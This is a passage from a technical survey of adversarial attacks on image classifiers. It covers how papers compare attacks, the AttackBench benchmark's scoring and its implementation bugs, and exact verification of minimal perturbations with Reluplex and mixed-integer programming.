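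Repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a query attack that makes no random choices, so repeating it on the same picture gives the same adversarial example. A different sample of pictures could still give a different success rate.

### The protocol from the 2017 competition

LI-Boost's budget of 16/255 and its ten steps are the usual settings for transfer attacks. They come from a competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and others at Google organised it, with separate contests for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. They released 1,000 development pictures, each with a true label and a target label. The pictures came from outside ImageNet but fitted its 1,000 classes, so papers call the set "ImageNet-compatible". The competition's budgets ranged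 from 4/255 to 16/255.

A team from Tsinghua University won both attack contests with MI-FGSM. In its paper on the method, the team used a perturbation limit of 16/255, ten iterations and four undefended networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. Later researchers copied these settings so they could compare their results with MI-FGSM's.

The budget and the number of steps have changed least. In 2026 Wang and colleagues still used both for untargeted attacks, along with the 1,000 pictures. They also still attacked Inception-v3, but ResNet-50 had become the usual surrogate, and half of the undefended models were vision transformers, which did not exist in 2017. Liu and Wang replaced the pictures with 5,000 from ImageNet's own validation set. The original four networks are also still in use. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) computes its examples on Inception-v3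 and tests them on the other three.

Success rates from papers that share a protocol are still only roughly comparable. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, Inception-v3 as victim, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps, Wang and colleagues report 37.4% success for MI-FGSM and 57.3% for VMI-FGSM. Liu and Wang report 34.5% and 54.4%, even though Xiaosen Wang is an author of both papers and both point to the same code library. The papers use different images and define success differently. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label, while Liu and Wang count any change from the victim's original label, whether or not that label was correct. If a researcher tested a new attack under Wang and colleagues' conditions but copied VMI-FGSM's figure from Liu and Wang, an attack no better than VMI-FGSM would appear to lead by almost 3 points.

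### How a table can favour the new attack

People who develop an attack try many settings for it but often run the older attacks at their published defaults. Liu and Wang varied the largest shift in LI-Boost and measured its success on the same eight undefended victims that appear in their results, while the baselines kept the parameters from their original papers. Those parameters were also chosen to give good results, but they may suit a different surrogate or number of steps.

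An established attack can fall well short of what its budget allows. In the ℓ1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, APGD fooled ViT-B/16, an undefended vision transformer, on 63.50% of pictures when there was no cap on the change to each pixel value, and on 67.25% when that change was capped at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run missed some successful perturbations that were available to it. A new attack could have beaten that run by almost 4 points using only perturbations that APGD finds when capped.

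The result also depends on which attacks are included in the comparison. On the same transformer, FMN reached 76.00%. A new ℓ1 attack with a 70% success rate would beat APGD and lose to FMN, so a paper that compared it only with APGD would report a clear win. Shirian and Vadaei disclose a similar limitation. Their gains of 2.52 to 17.70 points are over versions of APGD and PMA that they adapted to their own constraints, and they state that a specialised ℓ1 version of APGD remained stronger in a separate comparison.

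Some tables include attacks designed for a different task. Xu and colleagues describe RayS as limited to untargeted attacks. In the untargeted tests of Wang, Zuo and colleagues, it fooled six undefended ImageNet models on 98.8% to 100% of pictures within 10,000 queries, at ε = 0.05. In the targeted tests of Yuan and colleagues, it fooled DenseNet-121 on none of 1,000 pictures within 5,000 queries, despite a perturbation budget four times as large, while GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that RayS doesn't use a target picture, and they report that GuidedRay keeps a pronounced lead when RayS is given one. But the 40-point margin in the main table mostly reflects the use of RayS for a task it wasn't designed for, so GuidedRay's 4.7-point lead over HSJA is more informative.

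The same thing happens with transfer attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) compares a new attack, AdaGrad, with PGD, APGD and AutoAttack, among others. These are white-box attacks and aren't designed to transfer to a second model. APGD fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but the first of the other victim models on only 20.8%. The table also includes seven momentum-based attacks, such as MI-FGSM and PGN, which are more suitable baselines. The paper's claim that AdaGrad beats other gradient-based attacks on almost all models refers to the weaker, white-box group.

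Test conditions can also favor one attack over another. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a 13.5% advantage over the best earlier attack on defended models, measured after scaling or JPEG compression. Their attack uses those two operations as its trigger and is trained for them. The test is fair for what they set out to do, but it puts attacks designed without compression in mind at a disadvantage.

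Many papers on transfer attacks add their new method to existing attacks and compare each combination with the existing attack alone. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) does this with nine attacks. Its method, BMAT, uses Inception-v3 as a second model alongside the ResNet-50 surrogate, but only some of the competing attacks also use a second model.

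Liu and Wang use the same design, and their figures show its main weakness. The averages below cover only the eight undefended victims, whereas the printed averages also include the surrogate and the defences.

| Attack | Alone | With LI-Boost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 28.2% | 41.6% | 13.4 points |
| PGN | 78.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 points |

LI-Boost greatly strengthens MI-FGSM, but the combination is still far weaker than PGN alone. A paper that tested LI-Boost only on MI-FGSM could have reported the largest gain in this table for an attack too weak to be worth using. Liu and Wang avoid this problem by testing LI-Boost on 18 attacks, old and new.

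The attacks in the two columns also use different amounts of computation. LI-Boost averages 30 gradients at every step, or 300 over ten steps, while plain MI-FGSM computes ten in total, yet both count as ten-iteration attacks. Liu and Wang's timings give an idea of how much this can affect running time, with 0.07 seconds per picture for one gradient per step and 1.92 seconds for 25. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) avoids such mismatches by counting every forward and backward pass an attack makes through the network.

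Giving MI-FGSM 300 steps would not necessarily make the comparison fair, because extra steps can make an attack transfer worse. A better control would compute the additional 290 gradients differently, for instance on copies of the image with random noise added.

Finally, a paper may present several versions of its attack and claim the best result of each. Xu and colleagues test six versions against each of their two main ImageNet models. The versions differ in how many surrogates they use (zero, one or two) and whether they search a smaller space of perturbations. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with 10,000 queries, plain ARS-OPT needed a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 9.30, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.79. PARS-OPT with two surrogates needed only 3.05, but the closest competing attack, Prior-OPT, needed 3.12 with the same two surrogates. Most of the improvement over Sign-OPT therefore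 probably comes from the surrogates.

In the targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT wins at 2,000 queries. Four versions of the new attack split the wins at the six larger query budgets, so an attacker who had to pick one version in advance would not get all six. The case for the new method is stronger on the Swin transformer. In the untargeted test there at 10,000 queries, plain ARS-OPT scores 7.21 against 9.90 for Sign-OPT (lower is better), and PARS-OPT scores 3.23 against 4.90 for Prior-OPT with the same surrogates.

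### The case for authors' own tables

An attack's authors know which settings it needs, but a third party who runs it carelessly can understate its strength, just as the authors can understate a rival's. Outside comparisons also take time, so the authors' table is often the only evidence for a new attack.

Authors can also test why an attack works by removing or replacing one part at a time, which researchers call an ablation. Shirian and Vadaei found that their baselines put about 11% of the perturbation into the most sensitive tenth of the image, while their own attack put 19% to 30% there. They then replaced their attack's map of sensitive areas with random or reversed versions. Distributing the perturbation unevenly produced part of the gain, and using the correct map added more. This is better evidence for their explanation than outperforming APGD, because the versions differ only in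 the map.

Yuan and colleagues likewise tested the idea behind GuidedRay before testing the whole attack. On ImageNet, a direction taken from a picture of the target class reached that class in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a direction taken from a picture of another class.

Sometimes an author's argument stands without a results table. Liu and colleagues argue that PGD has the wrong objective because it lowers the correct class's probability, while the attack succeeds only if another class becomes more probable. They give two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct class has dropped to 30.25% but still leads the next class, at 20.24%, so the attack fails. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and another class has 57.45%, so the attack succeeds. Yet PGD's loss is higher for the first version. A reader can verify this from the four percentages, but they don't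 show how often the problem occurs or how much the proposed remedy helps.

Public code lets readers inspect the remaining choices. Yuan and colleagues released the code for all their experiments. Xu and colleagues link to a repository that also accompanies *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), an earlier paper by four of the same five people. It contains that paper's new attack and baselines. Anyone can rerun Sign-OPT with other settings and see whether the gap closes. But if shared code contains a weak version of a baseline, every paper that relies on it repeats the error.

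### What the gap between two attacks can establish

An attack's success rate is a minimum for the share of pictures on which a classifier is vulnerable. If GuidedRay finds valid adversarial examples for 40.2% of the pictures, then DenseNet-121 is vulnerable on at least that share within the budget, even if the comparison with other attacks is unfair. HSJA's 35.5% is also a minimum, because better settings might have raised it. But the 4.7-point difference between the two rates is not a minimum. GuidedRay led by that much with these settings on these pictures, and a tuned HSJA might have closed the gap.

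LI-Boost raised the average success of all 18 attacks in Liu and Wang's tables, so a lucky choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the gains. But all 18 comparisons use ten steps, the published defaults and 30 gradients per step, so they are not 18 independent confirmations. They are good evidence that LI-Boost helps existing attacks when given the computation it requires, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from shifting the perturbation and how much from the extra gradients.

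## White-box attacks re-run under common conditions

A third party can settle some of these doubts by running old and new attacks on the same models and images, with the same limit on computation. The largest such comparison of white-box attacks is probably AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks. The results are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the main attacks search, because small details of the search matter a great deal.

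### How the main attacks work

Cinà and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks as a single loop. The attack starts from a perturbation $\delta$, usually zero. It computes the gradient of a loss, turns the gradient into a step, takes the step, adjusts the step size and repeats. At the end it should return the best perturbation it found.

Three losses are common. One is the cross-entropy that FGSM uses, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Another is the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit:

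$$M(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} Z(x)_j$$

The attacker tries to lower the margin, which is positive while the classifier predicts the correct label and negative once the attack has succeeded. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

Suppose the logits are 12, 9 and 4, and the first class is correct. The margin is 3, the DLR is 3/8 and the correct class has a probability of about 95%. If another network's logits for the same picture are ten times as large, the label and the DLR stay the same, but the correct class's probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the difference to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit equals that difference, so it becomes zero too. An attack on a very confident classifier can therefore stall under cross-entropy and still make progress under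 the DLR.

PGD takes a fixed budget ε and repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current picture and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result to the nearest perturbation within the budget. Under ℓ∞ this is the clipping step of I-FGSM. Under ℓ2 the attack steps along $g_t/\|g_t\|_2$ and shrinks $\delta$ to length ε if it has grown longer. The user has to choose the step size $\alpha$, and a poor choice can make the attack overshoot or stop short.

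APGD removes that choice. It computes a PGD step $u$ with its current step size $\eta_t$, then mixes in some of its previous movement:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + 0.75\,(u - \delta_t) + 0.25\,(\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})\big)$$

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. It then resumes from the best point found so far. A variant, APGD$_t$, targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

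DeepFool (2016) treats the network as linear around the current picture. For each wrong class $k$, it computes $w_k = \nabla Z_k - \nabla Z_y$, the direction in which that class gains fastest on the correct one. On a linear network, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ would be $(Z_y - Z_k)/\|w_k\|_2$. A class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 6 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by only 2 with a gradient of length 2 is 1 away. DeepFool picks the nearest class and steps to its estimated boundary:

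$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \frac{Z_y - Z_k}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\, w_k$$

It repeats this until the label changes, usually within a few steps, then adds a slight overshoot and stops without looking for a smaller perturbation.

The Carlini–Wagner attack weighs size against success in one sum. Its ℓ2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(M(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big)$$

with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value. The constant $\kappa$, often 0, sets how decisively the wrong class must win. The weight $c$ is harder to choose. If it is too small, the attack keeps $\delta$ tiny and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs again and again, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success.

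DDN (2019) replaces those repeated runs with a budget that changes at every step:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_t & \text{if the current picture fools the classifier} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack moves $\delta$ along the normalised gradient and rescales it to length $\epsilon_{t+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the budget shrinks by 5% after each success and grows by 5% after each failure. The image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the attack uses the gradient steps to search for a place where the boundary is closer.

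FMN (2021) extends this idea from ℓ2 to all four norms and uses the margin as its loss. Until it first succeeds, it sets the budget with a linear estimate like DeepFool's, which is the current size of $\delta$ plus the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient. After that, it shrinks or grows the budget as DDN does, by a fraction that decreases during the run. FMN's perturbation can be smaller than the budget, whereas DDN's always uses all of it.

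ℓ0 poses a separate problem. The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a changed value and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack lowers the margin and this approximate count together. After each step, it sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier mislabels the image and lowers it otherwise.

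### DeepSec and its critic

Running many attacks on one platform does not help if the platform's code is wrong. In 2019 Ling and co-authors presented DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences together. NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, the project's page, lists 16 attacks, eight untargeted and eight targeted, and 13 defences.

In a poster at the same conference, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) praised DeepSec's goals but called its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". His most important charge for ranking attacks is that DeepSec used incorrect implementations, which greatly understated how well attacks and defences work. In another version of the critique, Carlini put the shortfall at a factor of two compared with existing baselines, which is larger than most margins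 in authors' own tables.

Carlini also objected that DeepSec computed its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tried them on the defended ones, which tests only whether the examples transfer. DeepSec also averaged each defence's robustness over the attacks. A defence that stops nine attacks completely and fails completely against a tenth would score 90%, although any attacker who knew this would use the tenth. The remaining objections concerned incorrect statistics, missing variance figures and conclusions that did not follow.

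Cinà and colleagues add that DeepSec tested a single, arbitrary perturbation budget. It computed 12 metrics, but none that could rank the attacks.

### The rules of AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues took code from six public libraries and, where they could, from the attacks' inventors, and treated each version as a separate entry. They ran each attack on up to five CIFAR-10 classifiers, using all 10,000 test pictures, and on four ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 pictures. On ImageNet they left out some of the versions that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. One model in each group is undefended: WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All attacks were untargeted.

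Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (which give the logits) and backward passes (which give gradients). That allows 1,000 steps for an attack that needs one of each per step. A wrapper around the model counts the passes without changing the attack's code. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper of Cinà and colleagues returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running but gets no further information from the model. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation that the attack tried, even if the attack returns a different one.

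A minimum-norm attack can use all its passes on one search, while a fixed-budget attack has to divide them among ten trial perturbation budgets in a line search, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

### The optimality score

For each image, the researchers take the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Together, these perturbations form a reference attack that no tested attack beats on any image. An attack's local optimality compares its robust accuracy curve with the reference attack's curve on one model.

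Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the robust accuracy under attack $a$ at budget ε, and let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which the reference attack has fooled the model on every picture. The area under the attack's curve is

$$A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

An attack that never succeeds leaves robust accuracy at the clean accuracy $\rho$ throughout, so its area is $\rho\,\epsilon_0$. Local optimality is the share of the possible reduction in area that the attack achieves:

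$$\mathrm{LO}_a = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{ref}}}$$

The local score is 0 for an attack that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ and 1 for an attack that matches the reference on every image. Global optimality is the unweighted average of the local scores over all tested models.

This invented example has two attacks and five pictures, one of which the model misclassifies before any attack. Each figure is the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

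| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The reference attack needs a budget of 4 to fool the model on every picture, so $\epsilon_0 = 4$. Clean accuracy is 0.8, so $\rho\,\epsilon_0 = 3.2$. A picture counts toward robust accuracy until the budget reaches its distance, so the area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above 4 counted as 4. The areas are 2.0 for A, 2.2 for B and 1.8 for the reference. A's local optimality is (3.2 − 2.0)/(3.2 − 1.8) = 1.2/1.4, or 86%. B's is 1.0/1.4, or 71%. If A scored 60% on a second model, its global optimality would be about 73%.

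The scale depends heavily on the hardest picture. If picture 5 needed a perturbation of 40 instead of 4, and B still did worse than A on it, the scores would rise to 99.1% for A and 98.3% for B, even with the same results on the other four pictures. Where $\epsilon_0$ is ten times the average smallest perturbation, an attack that scores 98% finds perturbations that are on average 18% larger than the reference, because the missing 2% is taken from a range nine times that average. A gap of one or two points between high scores may therefore matter to someone who needs the smallest possible perturbation.

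### Results on undefended and defended models

The main ranking uses global optimality, which combines results from one undefended model and three or four defended ones. The appendix gives local scores for the undefended WideResNet-28-10. The table below shows both for CIFAR-10. The averages for ALMA and Carlini–Wagner are calculated from their five local scores. ALMA and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks that adjust the balance between perturbation size and attack success during a single run.

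| Norm | Attack | Undefended model | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | ALMA | 97% | 70% |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 97% | 90.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 96% | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | APGD$_t$ | 98.9% | 92.2% |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 98.9% | 76% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 82% |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 67.2% | 40.6% |
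| ℓ∞ | I-FGSM | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| ℓ∞ | PGD | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 56.2% | 62.9% |

An attack's average score across models is a poor guide to its performance on undefended classifiers. ALMA ties for first place on the undefended model under both ℓ1 and ℓ2, but its average is outside the top five under either norm. The result that lowers its average most is against a defence that hides useful gradients, where it scores 17% under ℓ1 and 38% under ℓ2. A researcher who chose baselines from the published top five would leave out one of the strongest attacks on an undefended model.

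The older attacks do surprisingly well. I-FGSM, from 2016, reaches 98.4% under ℓ∞ with a line search and enough steps. The five-model averages imply about 99.7% for APGD$_t$ and 99.1% for APGD on the same model, a lead of at most about 1.3 points. Under ℓ2, 19 of the 42 implementations score between 95.5% and 98.9%, including three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A paper that reports a large gain over I-FGSM or Carlini–Wagner on a model like this one probably gave the older attack too few steps or poor settings.

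The choice of attack matters much more under ℓ0. σ-zero leads FMN by almost 10 points on the undefended model, and PDPGD, which does well under ℓ1, scores only 28.4%.

Cinà and colleagues published curves but no scores for the undefended ResNet-50. The ImageNet averages still imply minimum scores for the best attacks, because no local score can exceed 100%. DDN averages 98.6% over the four ImageNet models under ℓ2, so it must have scored at least 94% on ResNet-50, even if it scored 100% on the three defended models. The same calculation gives at least 99% for σ-zero under ℓ0 (average 99.8%) and about 97% for APGD$_t$ under ℓ∞ (average 99.2%). The leading attacks also come close to the reference on an undefended ImageNet model, but these minimum scores are not enough to rank them.

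Attacks under the same cap can still use very different amounts of computation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, APGD$_t$ used about 1,115 passes per picture to reach 98.9%. The trust-region attack, which adjusts its step to how well a local approximation of the network holds, reached 87.6% with 81 passes, and the original DeepFool code reached 67.2% with 28. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD beat PDPGD by 98% to 97.3% but took three times as long in the tests of Cinà and colleagues. The attack with the highest optimality may therefore be too slow for someone who has to attack millions of pictures.

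### The same attack in different code

The code an attack comes from can matter more than the choice of attack. The scores below all come from the undefended CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Norm | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | ℓ2 | Original, 97.6% | Foolbox, 66.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | AdvLib, 96.0% | TorchAttacks, 65.3% |
| I-FGSM | ℓ2 | Foolbox, 97.4% | ART, 34.2% |
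| PGD | ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 96.9% | ART, 77.4% |

The two versions of FMN differ by 31 points, about nine times the spread among the 19 best implementations under ℓ2. If Foolbox's FMN were the ℓ2 baseline for a new attack, the new attack could beat it easily and still be weaker than the other version. The TorchAttacks version of Carlini–Wagner stopped after about 400 passes on average, while AdvLib's used nearly all 2,000, so much of the TorchAttacks version's deficit may come from its default settings rather than a programming error.

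The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is between two implementations of APGD on ImageNet. The original code averaged 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library by two of the benchmark's authors, averaged 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Vanishing gradients on confident models could explain a gap like this, but testing that directly would require running one version with both losses.

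The 36.2% in the text conflicts with the published results table, which lists the original and AdvLib versions together at 95.9% under ℓ2. The 36.2% is also an average over four ImageNet models, three of them defended, so the score on the undefended ResNet-50 could be almost anything. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the original code scored slightly higher under ℓ2, with 97.9% against 96.8% for the AdvLib version.

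APGD also did badly in ART, another public library. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, its average dropped from 90.9% with the original code to about 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original uses one. Restarts normally help an attack, but here they use up the passes. If each trial budget allows 100 steps per start, five starts would take 1,000 passes, and the cap would end the line search after two budgets instead of ten. The attack might then never try the smaller budgets at which it could have succeeded.

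The restarts may not explain the whole drop. Part of it may come from comparing two different algorithms, since the 90.9% belongs to APGD-ℓ1, a version redesigned for ℓ1 that the results table lists only for the original code and AdvLib. On the undefended model, ART's APGD scored 12% under ℓ1 but 95.8% under ℓ2, only about two points behind the original. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the ART comparison as a warning to anyone who certifies a model's robustness with library code, but it includes no new experiments and so adds no independent support.

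Other faults are bugs or inefficiencies in the code. The original code of BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original, crashes if any picture in the batch lacks such a starting point. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails on certain labels, and Foolbox's FMN can crash under ℓ0. Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and of FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass on their difference would be enough, which leaves fewer steps when the number of passes is capped. On the undefended model under ℓ2, ART's Carlini–Wagner used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8%, 11 points less than AdvLib's.

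### Checks that expose a broken attack

A success rate of 60% can mean that the classifier is robust on 40% of the images or that the attack is faulty. Several checks help tell the two apart.

One check removes the limit on the perturbation. An attack should then succeed every time, since it could replace the whole picture. Cinà and colleagues take this check from a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and others, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and report each attack's success rate without a limit. On the undefended model under ℓ2, Foolbox's BB succeeded on only 5.4% of pictures and DeepRobust's PGD on 21.1%. A perturbation limit can't explain these low rates, so the fault must lie in the code, the settings or the way the benchmark ran the attacks.

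The check also reveals a problem in AttackBench's results. The TorchAttacks version of APGD has a success rate of 5.2% on this model, which is exactly the model's clean error. It made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never attacked the model. By the formula, its local optimality should be 0%, but the appendix by Cinà and colleagues gives about 66% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. At least one figure in each of those rows must be wrong. When the researchers processed images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, the same code shared first place under ℓ∞, with an average of 98.5% on CIFAR-10. The low success rate thus came from running this code on batches and is not evidence about APGD itself.

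Another check is whether the attack returns the best perturbation it found. Pintor, Demetrio and others showed in *Indicators of attack failure* (2022) that some implementations return the last one instead. This would be especially harmful for DDN, which keeps crossing the decision boundary and may succeed hundreds of times but still finish on an image that the classifier labels correctly. AttackBench's wrapper corrects for this, so its scores can be higher than those users get from the same library.

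An attack with many steps should also do at least as well as one with a single step. ART's version of Carlini–Wagner fails this test under ℓ∞ on the undefended model. It scored 42.3% with about 2,000 passes, while FGSM scored 56.2% with about 60, most of them used for the line search. A last check is to double the number of steps. If success rises noticeably, the attack had not converged and the earlier figure is too low. Cinà and colleagues rely on Pintor and others for the view that 1,000 steps are enough for convergence.

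### How far to trust the ranking

The reference attack is only as good as the attacks it is built from. If they all miss the same small perturbation, they can all score close to 100% and still be far from the true minimum. This is less likely with more than 100 implementations than in an ordinary paper, but many of them are copies of the same few attacks and follow similar gradients. A better attack would change the reference and lower the existing attacks' scores, so an optimality of 98% from 2025 is not directly comparable with 98% from a later edition.

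Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation with its default settings, which is realistic and avoids favouritism in tuning. But a default chosen for 100 steps may be poor for 1,000, so an attack can lose because of its defaults. The main exception was Carlini–Wagner. Most versions run 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, so the researchers shortened both the runs and the search over $c$ to fit the cap. The scores rank attacks under this cap, and the order might differ if the attacks ran longer.

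The rules also favor minimum-norm attacks, because only fixed-budget attacks have to split their passes among ten budgets. In a test at 8/255 alone, PGD or APGD could use all 1,000 steps there. This disadvantage makes these attacks' high scores under ℓ∞ more impressive.

The people who ran the benchmark had a stake in its results, since they include inventors of σ-zero, FMN, DDN and ALMA, as well as both developers of AdvLib. σ-zero ranks first under ℓ0 on both datasets, and DDN ranks first under ℓ2, tied with APGD on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues justify the limit of 1,000 steps as common practice by citing four papers, three of which introduced DDN, FMN and ALMA. Unlike Carlini–Wagner, those three attacks therefore ran for a number of steps their inventors had already used.

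The results give some evidence against simple favouritism, though. On the undefended model under ℓ2, APGD$_t$, which comes from another group, ties with ALMA for first place. APGD$_t$ and APGD also lead under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, ahead of FMN. Under ℓ0, σ-zero leads the next attack by about 10 points on the undefended model, a gap that a slightly favourable step limit would not easily explain.

The evidence on undefended models is also narrow, because detailed scores exist for only one CIFAR-10 network, with one figure per attack and no measure of how much it would vary between runs. Others can extend the test with *AttackBenchLib*, a later software package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues. It runs attacks from the original code and several libraries in the same framework, so someone developing a new attack could compare it with several versions of a baseline before publishing. The package's introductory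 example loads a standard CIFAR-10 model and attacks 1,000 pictures with APGD.

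## How close attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

The comparisons so far rank attacks against other attacks. Even AttackBench's reference is only the best result any tested attack found. For some small networks, however, a computer can prove the size of the smallest successful perturbation. An attack's distance from that minimum does not depend on which other attacks were tested.

### A case with an exact formula

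For a linear classifier with two classes, finding the minimum takes one division. Suppose a picture has only two values, and the classifier picks the first class whenever $3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$ is positive. For this picture the sum, or margin, is 10, so the attacker has to lower it by 10. With $w = (3, 4)$ for the weights, the smallest change that does this has the size

$$\|\delta\|_p = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

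The norm of the weights is therefore ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack.

| Norm of the perturbation | Smallest size | Change to the two values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 10/5 = 2 | −1.2 and −1.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | −1.43 and −1.43 |
| ℓ1 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 0 and −2.5 |

An attack that reports an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.2 is 10% above the optimum, even if it beat every rival in the paper. A report of 1.9 would mean that someone had made a mistake. (The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. At exactly 2 the two classes tie, so a real attack needs very slightly more.)

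### How a verifier finds the minimum

Many image classifiers are built from ReLUs, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and the smallest ℓ∞ or ℓ1 perturbation is easy to find. But a network with 72 such neurons has up to $2^{72}$, or about 5 sextillion, on-off patterns. An exact verifier is a program that rules out most of these patterns without checking them one by one.

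Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex. It extends a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Given a picture and a distance, Reluplex either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. The researchers started from an ordinary attack's result and ran a binary search over distances. Each proof raised the lower bound on the minimum distance, and each new example lowered the upper bound. They stopped when the bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

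The other kind uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each uncertain neuron a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, these constraints reproduce its output $y$ exactly:

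$$y \leq z - l(1-a), \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\,a, \quad y \geq 0$$

For example, suppose $l = -2$ and $u = 3$. If $a = 0$, the last two constraints force $y$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the first two force $y$ to equal $z$.

The solver first lets every switch take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem easy, but the answer may be smaller than the true minimum. The solver then solves two versions of the problem, one with a switch fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, and splits these further by fixing more switches. It drops any version whose answer is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. When no versions remain, that perturbation is the proved minimum.

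Each uncertain neuron can double the work, so the number of uncertain neurons matters more than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues show this with two defended networks for MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The larger network had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average only 312 could switch within the budget, and an image took 46 seconds. The smaller network had 4,804 ReLUs, of which 546 could switch, and an image took 136 seconds.

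Networks seem harder to verify after ordinary training than after adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues completed 81 of 90 ℓ∞ verification runs on an adversarially trained network but only 38 of 90 on its undefended counterpart. They could not explain the difference.

### A certified lower bound is not the minimum

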